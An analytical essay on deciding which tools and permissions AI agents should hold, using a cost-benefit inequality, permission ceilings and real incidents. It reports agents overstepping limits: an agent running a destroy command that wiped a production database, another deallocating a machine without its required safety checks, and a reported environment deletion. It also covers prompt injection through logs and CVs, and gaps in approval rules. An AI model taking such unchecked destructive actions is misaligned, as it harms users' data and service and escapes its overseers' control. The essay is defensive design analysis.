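HSE's guidance for hazardous installations, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, adds that any savings the employer makes from a safety measure should be set against its cost. For example, if withholding a tool saves the company the expense of monitoring it, that saving reduces n·v.

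HSE has no formula for the factor and leaves it to judgement in each case, but some of its divisions use rules of thumb. One division starts from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it uses 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high. These numbers come from nuclear safety and have no special authority for software, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. The factor should be higher when the possible harm is more serious, and may need to be higher still when the harm would affect the public.

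The factor also determines who has to make the case. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the employer is presumed to adopt the safety measure, so the process is not an even balancing of costs and benefits. For agents, this means the team that wants the capability must show it is worth having. That seems right, since the team usually knows the benefits well and has an incentive to be optimistic about the risks.

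### Estimating the loss

The loss L is hard to estimate from a list of tools. OpenAI offers three measures for assessing an agent deployment, and together they give a reviewer a way to start:

- the reachable surface: everything the agent can read or change, and everywhere it can send information;
- the effective blast radius: the harm that its security controls leave possible;
- the maximum completed effect: the worst result it can bring about before an independent check.

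In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company. Requiring a person to approve each message prevents the agent from sending one on its own, but by then it has already read the records, and the approval doesn't block other routes by which it could disclose them. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send.

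For the inequality, the reachable surface lists the harms to consider, and the effective blast radius shows which remain and how serious they could be. The maximum completed effect helps determine what counts as one wrongful use. An attacker who finds an instruction that makes the HR assistant reveal interview notes can use it again on the next applicant's file. If nobody checks until the end of the week, the loss to estimate is a week of disclosures rather than one. Treating each disclosure as a separate accident would make L too small, and a reviewer who estimated m from isolated mistakes would probably miss the repetition too.

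OpenAI doesn't express any of these measures in money or attach probabilities to them. The measures describe how bad the harm could be, so a reviewer who uses the worst outcome for L will overstate the average loss. That is reasonable for a first check, because a capability that passes on the worst outcome needs no finer estimate. If the capability fails, the reviewer can separate the kinds of wrongful use, calculate m·L for each, and add the results.

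### Problems with weighing

The most obvious weakness is that m is usually a guess. A company can count useful tasks in its records, but before deployment it has no record of the agent's wrongful uses. Even a past record may be a poor guide once attackers learn a new method or the company changes the model. Parkinson and colleagues assign costs to an agent's access only to rank the alternatives, and say that these costs are neither probabilities of compromise nor estimates of loss. Reading might have a cost of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, but the exact numbers matter less than their order.

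A ranking avoids false precision, but it can't tell a company whether the safest way of doing a job is safe enough. One way to ask less of the guess is to work out how often misuse would have to happen for the capability to fail. The break-even rate is

m = n·v ÷ (k·L).

With the first set of figures for the interview notes and k at 3, this is £1,000 ÷ £60,000, or once in 60 months. The reviewer then only has to judge whether the company can be confident that damaging disclosures will happen less than once in five years, rather than estimate their exact rate. The company probably can't be confident of that for a public assistant that anyone can try to manipulate.

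HSE also warns that the inputs to such calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a result that depends on a smaller margin is not compelling. The interview notes passed with k at 1 because £1,000 is two and a half times £400. That pass was not convincing by HSE's standard, since misuse might be three times as frequent as the company expected.

Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem. HSE's checklist has a worked example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt another 300 less severely. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At HSE's 2003 values, the casualties would amount to about £37 million. Multiplying that by the annual probability and the 25 years gives a benefit of only £9,283 for removing the risk entirely. HSE considers a disproportion factor above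 10 unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000 at most.

The arithmetic is correct, and with good data on many similar plants it might be a sensible way to divide a safety budget, but it can be misleading for a single agent. An expected loss of £371 a year could come from frequent small errors or from a tiny chance of losing every customer record and its backup. A company can absorb small errors but may not survive losing all its records. The estimate is also least reliable for such a disaster, because nobody has seen enough of them to distinguish a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000. If the estimate assumed the former and the latter were true, the expected loss would be a hundred times higher.

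The inequality also adds up gains and losses in pounds without regard to who gets them, so a large enough saving for the company can outweigh any harm to applicants. The company saves money when its HR assistant answers applicants, but an applicant whose interview notes leak gains nothing from the savings. The problem is worse if the company counts only its own losses, such as fines, and leaves out the applicant's distress or lost job prospects.

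HSE's method partly addresses this by counting reduced risk to workers, the public and the wider community as benefits of a safety measure, while counting only the employer's costs. When estimating L, an agent's deployer should likewise include harm to everyone. Using a higher k for people who don't share in the benefits also helps, but a large enough saving would still justify exposing them to risk.

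### Ceilings that no benefit can buy

The alternative is to rule some capabilities out without weighing them. In the design that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent can ask for more access at a cost that counts against a limited budget. Before calculating that cost, the software checks the request against a ceiling, a set of rules about what the agent must never hold. The agent therefore can't get anything the ceiling forbids, however large its budget. In their GitHub example, the ceiling rules out deletions, administrative changes and certain combinations of access.

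The law also sets such ceilings. The EDPS distinguishes rights that a government may limit, such as privacy, from absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured. Absolute rights cannot be weighed against other aims. Even when a government may limit a right, a measure that empties the right of its essential content is unlawful, whatever its advantages.

A ceiling avoids the problems of weighing because it needs no estimate of m. Nobody can get around it by being optimistic about the agent, and an attacker cannot make the forbidden action seem worthwhile. A ceiling can also be set by someone other than the people who want the capability. In the proposed design, the organisation's security function sets the ceiling, and the agent's owner sets the range of access below it.

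The protection still depends on the ceiling covering every route by which the agent can act. If a tool has its own stored credential that the system has no record of, the agent may be able to do something that the ceiling forbids.

Someone who prefers weighing could argue, with some truth, that a ceiling is just a weighing done earlier. A rule against all deletions hardly hinders an assistant that fixes builds, but it would prevent the HR assistant from erasing a withdrawn application, which is part of its job. Somebody has to compare the benefits and harms to decide where the rule belongs. A ceiling can also do serious harm in the rare case where the forbidden action is the only remedy.

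Still, it matters who does the weighing and when. A security team that decides in advance that no agent may delete backups can consider the worst outcomes without pressure from a deadline or a customer. The rule also replaces the estimate for very rare and very large harms, where the estimate is least reliable. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that authority whose misuse cannot be undone should be above the ceiling or require approval for each use, because a budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but a disclosure can happen in seconds.

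HSE combines the two approaches. Its guidance for sites with major accident hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, refers to a model with three regions of risk. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the middle are tolerable if the employer has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable, and those at the bottom are broadly acceptable. The checklist therefore says that cost-benefit analysis alone cannot justify intolerable risks.

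Combining ceilings with weighing is a better model for agents than either approach alone. A few ceilings should rule out effects that the company could not recover from, or that would seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk. Below them, the deployer removes excess authority and weighs what is left. Each ceiling should name the operation and the resource, as in "delete backups of customer data". A broad ban on "dangerous tools" would reopen the argument about what counts as dangerous, and would probably block legitimate work.

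### When an agent has too little

An agent can also have too few capabilities for its purpose. The GitHub assistant with two read-only tools has no excess authority when it summarises issues, but it can't fix the build. If fixing builds is part of its purpose, those two tools match that purpose no better than a surplus would. The company is withholding a capability even though n·v is well above k·m·L.

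The restriction may not make the company safer. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can discourage people from using an agent or push them towards alternatives with less oversight. A developer who can't get write access for the company's assistant might connect a personal one with a classic token. The company would then have an agent with the 40 tools and access to every repository, but no record of what it did and no way to stop it.

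A comparison with the next narrower option should therefore include what people would do if they had only that option. If half the developers would turn to unapproved assistants, the risk of the narrower option includes the risk of those assistants. This argument is easy to abuse, because a team can always claim that its members will break the rules unless they get what they want. A reviewer should ask for evidence, such as how often the agent's limits block legitimate tasks and what users do next.

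OpenAI recommends that operators know which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It also suggests that teams start with a clearly defined purpose and limited access while they are still gaining confidence in a deployment, and consider wider capabilities once they have evidence that the limits work. Starting this way reduces coverage somewhat in the first months, but it gives the company its first real data for n and m.

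## Does an incident-response agent need the power to delete?

Anthropic and Microsoft both run incident-response agents without giving them a general power to delete. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the comparison between the SRE agent and the HR assistant, which is that an agent needs to delete resources to repair outages. The assumption is plausible because engineers do sometimes remove faulty servers.

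### What outages call for

The repairs an SRE agent might make differ mainly in how much harm a mistake would do. In the table, a disposable instance is one of several identical servers that hold no data of their own and that the cloud platform can recreate from a template.

| Action | When an outage calls for it | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | Always | No change to the service, but the agent may see sensitive data |
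| Restart a service | A hung program, or one that keeps using more memory | A short interruption |
| Add capacity | Too much traffic, or full storage | Higher costs |
| Stop a machine | A faulty server that is harming the rest of the service | Everything on the machine stops until someone starts it again |
| Delete a disposable instance | A faulty server that a restart doesn't fix | Less capacity until the replacement is ready |
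| Delete a database | Almost never | Loss of the data, unless a separate backup survives |

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, part of the documentation for the Azure SRE Agent, lists restarting and scaling as typical repairs. In its example, an alert reports that a service is using 94% of its memory. The agent finds that memory use has been rising for two hours, that nobody has recently deployed new code, and that a restart fixed a similar problem before. It proposes another restart, a person approves it, and memory use falls to 42%. This is the vendor's own illustration, so it doesn't show how often a restart is enough.

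*Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories*, by the practitioner msandbu (2026), describes two real outages at one customer. In the first, visitors to a website saw an error page even though every server was running. The agent found that the service in front of the site wasn't passing on traffic because a security certificate had expired. Replacing a certificate doesn't require deleting a server. In the second outage, users of remote desktops got black screens or temporary profiles because a storage account had reached its limit.

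Full storage is one of the better arguments for a delete tool, because removing old files frees space immediately. But adding storage usually restores the service too, and nobody has to decide during an outage which files are safe to lose. Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of posts about the product, includes a guide for web servers. It warns that a full disk can take a site down, but it leaves log clean-up to the customer's team and has the agent only diagnose the problem and recommend a fix.

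Two outages are too few to show how often engineers need to delete something. When Microsoft made the product generally available in 2026, it reported that its own teams had deployed more than 1,300 of these agents, which had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. That suggests an agent can be useful at scale with little or no deletion. But Microsoft's count isn't broken down by type of repair, and people may have deleted something by hand to resolve some of those incidents.

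### Responding without deleting

Anthropic's incident-response agent has only its three tools, for reading logs, using Slack and drafting a review document. Clinton reports how the company assessed it in answer to the four questions it asks about every agent:

- What untrusted content does it take in? None, because the logs and Slack are internal, so an attacker would need an insider or a compromised account.
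- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? It can read, post Slack messages and create new documents under its own service account. It can't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems.
- What is the blast radius? At worst, some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted channel.
- What can the company observe? Every action goes to its security monitoring system, so anything unexpected should come to light within minutes.

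The answer about untrusted content is the least convincing. Clinton defines such content as anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, and production logs often qualify. For example, a web server's log usually records the address a visitor requested, and the visitor can put almost any text in that address. Anthropic may remove such text, but Microsoft designs its agent on the assumption that a "poisoned log line" could one day mislead it. If one misled Anthropic's agent, the agent might post something false in Slack but couldn't delete a server, so the limits on its actions protect the company even if the answer about its inputs is wrong.

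This agent's original job was to manage the response to an incident, not to repair anything, so it doesn't prove that a repair agent can work without deletion. It has since moved closer to repair work. After the model upgrade, it began asking a second agent for code fixes, and Clinton wrote in July 2026 that these requests were now a regular part of the company's response. The incident agent still has no delete tool.

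The Azure SRE Agent does make repairs, but it starts with read-only access, and the customer has to grant it permission to change anything. In August 2026, Microsoft's engineers described a production boundary in which the agent reads without asking, waits for approval before it changes anything, and cannot delete. According to *Execute Mitigations*, the agent never runs Azure commands that delete or remove resources, whatever its permissions, and sends users to the Azure portal to delete things themselves.

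The approval requirement is less firm than the engineers' description suggests. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, as it stood in October 2026, a new agent starts in Review mode, where it proposes changes to Azure resources and waits for approval. But an incident response plan, which tells the agent what to do when an alert arrives, defaults to Autonomous mode, where the agent acts immediately. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so a customer who accepts the default gets less protection than Microsoft advises. The engineers may have been describing how Microsoft runs its own production systems.

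Customers can add their own rules, which Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* divides into "allow", "ask" and "deny". The sample rules deny Azure delete commands as well as delete commands in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. These rules have some gaps:

- An "ask" rule makes the agent wait only in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, the software approves the action automatically.
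- A rule written for shell commands doesn't cover Python scripts, which need a rule of their own.
- An administrator can write a hook, a script that checks each action, and a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a "deny" rule.

A customer who relies on these rules therefore has to check the mode, the hooks and the other tools as well.

Microsoft's newer features follow much the same approach. In November 2026 it announced a version of the agent for debugging individual applications, which can read and propose fixes but never changes anything. It also announced connections to AWS and Google Cloud, where what the agent can do depends partly on the roles the customer assigns in those clouds. Another post in the collection describes using the agent to find resources that a company pays for but may not use. An unattached disk may look like waste even though someone is keeping it for recovery,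 so the post treats such a finding as "not deletion approval".

### Operation, target and evidence

A ban on delete commands is easy to enforce, but an agent can do serious damage with other commands. In Microsoft's example, an agent deallocated a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs on the provider's hardware. Deallocating it stops the machine and releases the hardware. The machine's disks remain, so someone can restart it, but everything that ran on it is unavailable until then.

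Microsoft had told the agent to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine. Once, it had finished three when it lost access to the logging service. It matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe and deallocated the machine, when it should have stopped and asked a person. The agent had permission, there was no attacker, and the approval policy didn't intercept the route it used. A ban on deletion wouldn't have helped either, because deallocation deletes nothing.

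Microsoft concludes that no policy can classify actions such as restarting, scaling or deallocating from the command alone. The risk depends on three things:

- the operation, such as restarting a machine or deallocating it;
- the target, such as a disposable test machine or one that a critical production service depends on;
- the evidence, such as proof that a machine no longer responds, as opposed to a check that is missing or that the model made up.

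In the deallocation case, the agent was allowed to perform the operation and may even have targeted the right machine, but it lacked the evidence from two of the five checks. Even if both would have passed, making deallocation harmless, the agent was wrong to go ahead because it couldn't know that when it acted.

Microsoft's planned solution is a guard, a program separate from the agent's reasoning that would score each proposed action on all three. Low-risk actions with current evidence would proceed, while actions on critical targets or with weak evidence would go to a person. Microsoft is still building the guard and calls it the least settled part of its design, so it isn't yet a reason to give an agent more power.

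The claim about commands is right for actions in the middle of the range, but too strong as a general rule. A company doesn't need to see the evidence to know that an SRE agent shouldn't delete the customer database, and Microsoft itself blocks deletion by command. The company can also fix many targets in advance, because Azure lets a customer limit a role to a single resource. Permissions can therefore set the allowed operations and targets before an outage, but the evidence can change from minute to minute, so something has to check it at the time.

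A reviewer reading a list of permissions should also check whether the agent can assign roles. Assigning a role gives a person or program new permissions, but *Execute Mitigations* classes the command that does this as an ordinary write. If the agent's own permissions allow it to assign roles, it could give another program the right to delete without deleting anything itself.

### Two deletions that went wrong

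In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, failed in one region of mainland China. The outage reportedly lasted about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* entry. The *Financial Times* attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, which had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Information Age adds that Kiro chose this as the most efficient way to fix a problem in production. The claim about Kiro comes from several anonymous Amazon employees, according to a press summary in the AI Incident Database.

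Amazon, the only party to have given a first-hand account, blames user error. It says that someone had misconfigured a role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manually. It also says that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A spokesperson also told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

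Amazon disputes the cause but doesn't describe what Kiro did, and the two accounts could both be true. The agent may have chosen a bad repair, and a misconfigured role may have made that repair possible. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, which is a reason to narrow the role, whoever holds it. If the *Financial Times* is right, the case is also evidence against using deletion as a repair. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a recognised way to fix it, but the service is down until the rebuild is finished.

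Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* gives a fuller first-hand account of the deletion at DataTalks.Club, a platform for data courses. In February 2026, Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the other site in the same setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice.

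Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of existing resources and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent was doing this one resource at a time, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with an old one that listed the course platform. It then proposed to finish the job with Terraform's destroy command, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue.

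The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups he could see. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course results. AWS support found a copy he could not see and restored it a day later. One table in it had 1,943,200 rows.

Unlike the HR assistant, this agent had a job that included deletion, and the request to remove unwanted duplicates was reasonable. But the agent went from deleting individual resources to destroying everything in a state file, and its target changed when the old file replaced the new one. Its evidence about which resources were duplicates predated that swap. If the agent's permissions had covered only resources created that evening, the same command would have failed when it reached the database.

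Rating the tool beforehand is another way to catch this problem. In *Tools Give Models Hands*, petermccannstrain scores tools from 0 to 3 on how far a mistaken call can reach, how hard it is to undo, and how late anyone outside the agent would notice. A single 3 rules out unattended use, and the destroy command with Grigorev's broad credentials scores close to 3 on all of them. Those scores would have been a good reason to withhold the command, but scoring a tool doesn't help an agent detect that it has the wrong state file.

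Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups whose recovery he had never fully tested. He now runs every destructive command himself, keeps backups outside Terraform, and has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. These changes were sensible for him, but they don't rule out letting other agents delete things. His agent was doing cleanup that could have waited until morning, whereas an SRE agent may have to act while customers can't use the service.

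### A right to replace

To end an outage, an engineer may need to stop sending traffic to a faulty server or replace it with a healthy one. Neither requires permanently erasing anything. A general permission to delete combines these effects with permanent erasure, so a company should consider each one separately before deciding what the agent needs.

Some systems already make part of this separation. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion* (2026) describes a setting for Entra, Microsoft's system for managing the identities of users and programs. An administrator can still delete a protected identity, which makes it inactive, but nobody can permanently erase it for seven days. Even recoverable deletion can disrupt services that depend on the identity, so an agent shouldn't get that power just because someone can reverse it.

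The strongest case for giving an incident-response agent delete permission is to let it replace a disposable instance during outage repair. Even then, the agent often doesn't need a delete command. Microsoft's sample rules for Kubernetes deny delete commands but, for one specialised agent, allow "rollout" commands, which can restart an application by creating new copies and removing the old ones. The agent requests the replacement, and the platform controls which copies are removed and when. If a platform has no such function, the company could let the agent delete servers directly, but only within a named group that the platform automatically refills.

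The inequality n·v ≥ k·m·L shows why this permission is easier to justify than a general one. *Execute Mitigations* estimates that a person needs about ten minutes to carry out a fix by hand. Suppose that each minute of an outage costs £50 and that the agent has to replace a faulty server twice a month (all figures except the ten minutes are invented). Acting without a person then saves £500 each time, or £1,000 a month. If the agent wrongly replaces a healthy server once every two months, at a cost of £100, the expected loss is £50 a month. The permission satisfies the inequality even with a caution factor of 10. Extending it to databases would add risk but no useful repairs, so the extension would not be justified.

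The company should also remove the broader permission rather than rely only on a filter in the agent's software. An Azure customer might give the agent the Contributor role on a group of resources, which lets it manage everything in the group. The software would still refuse to run delete commands, but an attacker who stole the agent's credentials could use them without that software. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who compromised the identities of ordinary programs, not AI agents, and used Contributor and similar roles. The attacker made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts within about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts were lost. Resource locks and deletion protection stopped some of the deletions. A custom Azure role is the better choice for the SRE agent because the customer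 can specify which actions it allows and leave out deletion.

The SRE agent, then, should be allowed to replace one server at a time, within a named group that stores no data. Before replacing a server, it should have one current health check showing that the server has failed and another showing that enough of the remaining servers are healthy. If either check is unavailable, the agent should call a person. The second check matters because a fault in the monitoring system could make every server look broken, and an agent that replaced them all would cause a worse outage than the one it was trying to fix.

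Some outages will still call for another kind of deletion. For example, a damaged message in a queue might crash every program that tries to read it. If this happens often, the company can let the agent move damaged messages from that queue to a separate one, where an engineer can examine them later. For rarer cases, the agent can identify the resource and prepare the command for a person to run. At night, however, the outage may continue until someone wakes up, so a small company without staff on call might reasonably grant a few additional specific permissions.

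Even then, those permissions shouldn't include deleting a production database. If the data is corrupt, the agent or an engineer can restore a backup as a new database and direct the service to it. The old database can stay until someone confirms that the restored copy is complete.

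## Why can the same tool be acceptable in one deployment and not in another?

An SRE agent and a public HR assistant differ in both purpose and audience. Engineers use the first, while anyone on the internet can talk to the second. If a delete tool is acceptable for one but not the other, comparing them doesn't show whether the purpose or the audience is responsible. A reviewer can find out by changing only the audience, and then only the purpose.

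An SRE agent that is allowed to replace disposable instances could read only internal logs that outsiders can't influence, or it could also read text that outsiders can write, such as the addresses visitors request from a web server. Similarly, an HR assistant that is allowed to delete applicants' records could serve only HR staff or anyone who visits the company's website.

The table applies the inequality n·v ≥ k·m·L to each version for one month, with k at 1 and invented figures.

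| Agent and audience | Benefit (n·v) | Expected loss (m·L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE agent, internal logs only | 10 × $500 = $5,000 | 0.1 × $2,000 = $200 | Passes |
| SRE agent, outsiders' text as well | 10 × $500 = $5,000 | 3 × $2,000 = $6,000 | Fails |
| HR assistant, staff only | 5 × $20 = $100 | 0.02 × $2,000 = $40 | Passes |
| HR assistant, public | 5 × $20 = $100 | 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000 | Fails |

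Both agents pass with the narrower audience and fail with the wider one, although the tool, the purpose and the benefit stay the same. The purpose still matters because it determines how much misuse the company can accept. If each wrongful deletion costs $2,000, the SRE agent's benefit offsets 2.5 deletions a month, while the HR assistant's offsets only one every 20 months.

If the HR assistant's tool deleted servers instead of applicants' records, it would fail with either audience, because it would have no useful uses.

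A company can sometimes fix a fail without removing the tool. The SRE agent fails in the second row because outsiders' text can influence its decision to replace a server. The company could instead base that decision on the cloud platform's own health checks, which visitors can't write.

### What a public audience changes

A public agent usually has more sessions, but more honest use shouldn't much change the ratio of useful work to harm. If twice as many honest applicants use the HR assistant, useful deletions and honest mistakes should both roughly double. Attackers change the ratio because they add misuse without adding useful work. They can also keep trying. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63), and can then reuse the wording that worked.

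The company also doesn't know who the visitors are. HR staff sign in with company accounts, but a visitor can type any name into a chat window. Requiring applicants to sign in helps, but it doesn't settle what the assistant may do for them. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, makes this point with an employee who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. Neither her sign-in nor her request determines what the assistant may do on her behalf.

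Requiring applicants to sign in does not stop hostile text either. An applicant can register under a real name and upload a CV containing hidden instructions, so the company has to assume that some of what the assistant reads is an attack.

Public callers almost always have less authority than the agent. An applicant can't delete anything from the company's database, but the agent can, which makes it a potential confused deputy. The gap exists inside companies too. Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data company Immuta, notes in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that one agent may work for several employees with different permissions. He thinks an agent shouldn't automatically receive everything that even a single user can access.

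In *Capabilities Can't See Your Agent's Objective*, the software developer Jelmer Snoeck describes two of his own agents that have the same tools available. His personal agent prepares him for meetings by reading his calendar, his private messages and the transcripts of his one-to-one conversations. The other agent writes a weekly recap for his team and reads only public channels and team meetings. If it could read his private messages, a colleague might get them just by asking it.

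### Whose authority the agent uses

Some users of the Azure SRE Agent are only allowed to look at incidents, while others are allowed to change production systems, so the same tool can be acceptable for one user and not for another. Microsoft handles this with a rule that the environment the agent runs in may narrow the authority of the caller (the person the agent is working for), but the agent must never widen it.

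A caller can get the agent to do only what both the caller's own authority and the environment allow. Suppose an engineer may restart any of 12 services, but the environment for this incident gives the agent access to only three. She can have the agent restart those three. A colleague who may only read logs can't have it restart any of them, even though it can do so for the engineer.

Microsoft's engineers describe four roles. Readers can observe the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change how it behaves for others. Operators manage what the team shares, and administrators can also approve or delegate high-privilege actions. Before the agent starts reasoning, the software uses the caller's role to determine which tools, resources, memories and credentials the agent can use.

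The memory restrictions prevent a user with few rights from indirectly influencing actions that he couldn't request himself. Without them, he could tell the agent that the servers in a certain group are always safe to replace, and the agent might remember this and rely on it in an administrator's session. The rule therefore covers shared memory and shared connections to other systems as well as direct requests.

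The product's documentation has a simpler version with three built-in roles. A Reader can view incidents but not chat, a Standard User can chat and request actions, and only an Administrator can approve them. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an engineer with the Standard User role writes "Fix the config issue". The agent drafts a plan but can't carry it out until a manager with the Administrator role approves it.

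That approval is important because the fix may use permissions that the engineer doesn't have. The agent first checks whether its managed identity, the account Azure provides for it, has the necessary permissions, and uses that account if it does. If not, the agent can ask to borrow a person's permissions, which Microsoft says only an administrator can authorise. When a manager approves the engineer's request, the authority comes from the manager, so the agent hasn't expanded anyone's permissions.

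The same process applies when the agent works autonomously, but there may be no manager or obvious caller. An alert might start the work, and a log line written by an outsider might influence what the agent does next. The rule doesn't help much if nobody knows whose authority should set the limit, so the company has to limit the managed identity's permissions enough that anyone who steers the agent gains very little.

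The rule also depends on software that can have faults. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a flaw in the agent's gateway, published in April. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports a second flaw with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. A missing authorisation check let attackers get past the agent's security boundary and reach the infrastructure it manages. A company that relies on callers' roles should therefore still limit what the agent can do for its most powerful caller.

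### The Instagram support assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced the worldwide launch of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). Meta listed resetting passwords among the things the assistant could do or would soon be able to do. It had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with "select cases in the U.S. and Canada". Helping these people was a reasonable purpose, but Meta couldn't confirm their identity with a password.

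On 31 May, Meta discovered that outsiders were using an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how. Someone locked out of an account could ask the tool to email a password-reset link. Because of a bug, the system sent the link to whatever address the person gave, without checking that it belonged to the account. The attacker could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

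Meta's filing with the Maine Attorney General dates the breach to 17 April and lists 20,225 people affected. That would be about 460 a day until Meta discovered the problem. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, describes the total as a minimum. But in its letter, Meta calls its Nebraska figure an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' real owners. If Meta counted the same way nationally, the true total may be lower than 20,225.

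Early reports put more of the blame on the chatbot. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* concluded that handing critical functions to AI is extremely risky. It linked the hackers' claims to a series of takeovers, including that of the Obama White House account. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker connects from near the target's home town, asks for a password reset and opens a chat with the assistant. The attacker then tells the assistant to link the account to a new email address, and it sends a one-time code to that address.

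Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. If Meta is right, the attackers didn't need to manipulate the model, and an ordinary web form with the same bug would have sent out the same links. However, only Meta has described the code, and it has an interest in blaming a bug rather than its decision to use a chatbot.

By Meta's description, this was an ordinary security fault in a tool the agent needed for its purpose, since account recovery involves resetting passwords. Meta switched the tool off and said it would fix the address check before relaunching it, which fits this reading.

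The fault did, however, give the tool more capability than its purpose required. The tool was supposed to help people into their own accounts, but it could send a stranger a reset link for someone else's account. Amit Zavery, president of the software company ServiceNow, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) that tighter scoping and a real-time check on the bot's authority might have caught the error. His company has a commercial interest in such controls, but he has a point. This bug would have been harmless if the tool had been able to send links only to the address already on file. People who had also lost access to their email would have needed a different route, with stronger proof of identity.

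### A recruitment assistant

Most McDonald's franchisees use a recruitment platform called McHire, where applicants chat with a bot named Olivia. The bot, made by Paradox.ai, collects their contact details and asks which shifts they can work. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a login page for Paradox.ai staff and tried "123456" as both the username and the password. As they report in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, this made them administrators of a test restaurant.

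They then applied for a job at the test restaurant and looked at how the system fetched their application. The request identified the application by a number, which was about 64 million. When they lowered the number, the system returned another applicant's name and contact details without checking whether they were allowed to see that information. They concluded that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants.

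Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) confirms the old password and the missing check but disputes the scale of the exposure. It describes the records as chat interactions, not job applications, and adds that most contained no personal information. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which identified a candidate, and Paradox is confident that no other outsider used the account. The company presumably knows its database better than the researchers, but it has a reason to play it down.

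Both sides agree on the cause, an ordinary security fault that didn't depend on any of Olivia's tools. Carroll and Curry had earlier tried a prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because Olivia could give only a fixed set of replies. This suggests that a narrow agent gives attackers less to exploit, though one brief attempt doesn't prove that Olivia was secure.

In this case, limiting the agent wasn't enough to protect the records, because there was another way to reach them. Something similar happened at Chattr, which makes a hiring assistant for fast-food companies. Hackers got into the software behind the assistant and, according to 404 Media, were apparently able to accept or reject applicants. A reviewer estimating m should therefore include faults in the surrounding software as well as possible manipulation of the model. We can't tell from these incidents how often people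 talk a properly built assistant into misusing its tools.

### An assistant that erases records on request

A public HR assistant may have a good reason to delete records. An applicant who withdraws might want the company to erase their application, and handling such requests can be part of the assistant's job. The public HR assistant failed the test above because it could permanently delete any applicant's record at any visitor's request.

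Suppose the company makes three changes: applicants must verify their identity, the assistant can delete only the requester's own record, and staff can restore deleted records for a limited time. If there are still 0.5 wrongful deletions a month but each now costs only $20 to fix, the expected loss is 0.5 × $20 = $10. The benefit is still $100, which exceeds the expected loss, so the permission passes.

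This calculation is cautious because it changes only L. Verifying identity and protecting other people's records should also reduce m, the number of wrongful deletions. Some would still happen, for instance if an attacker has taken over an applicant's email account, or if the assistant treats "I'd like to withdraw from Tuesday's interview" as a request to erase the whole application.

Instagram's system accepted an email address from the person making the request, so the company's HR assistant should send its confirmation to the address already on file. McHire's system returned whichever record matched the number in the request, so the deletion tool should identify the record from the applicant's signed-in session and have no field for a record number. Then the assistant can't select someone else's application, even if it follows an attacker's instructions.

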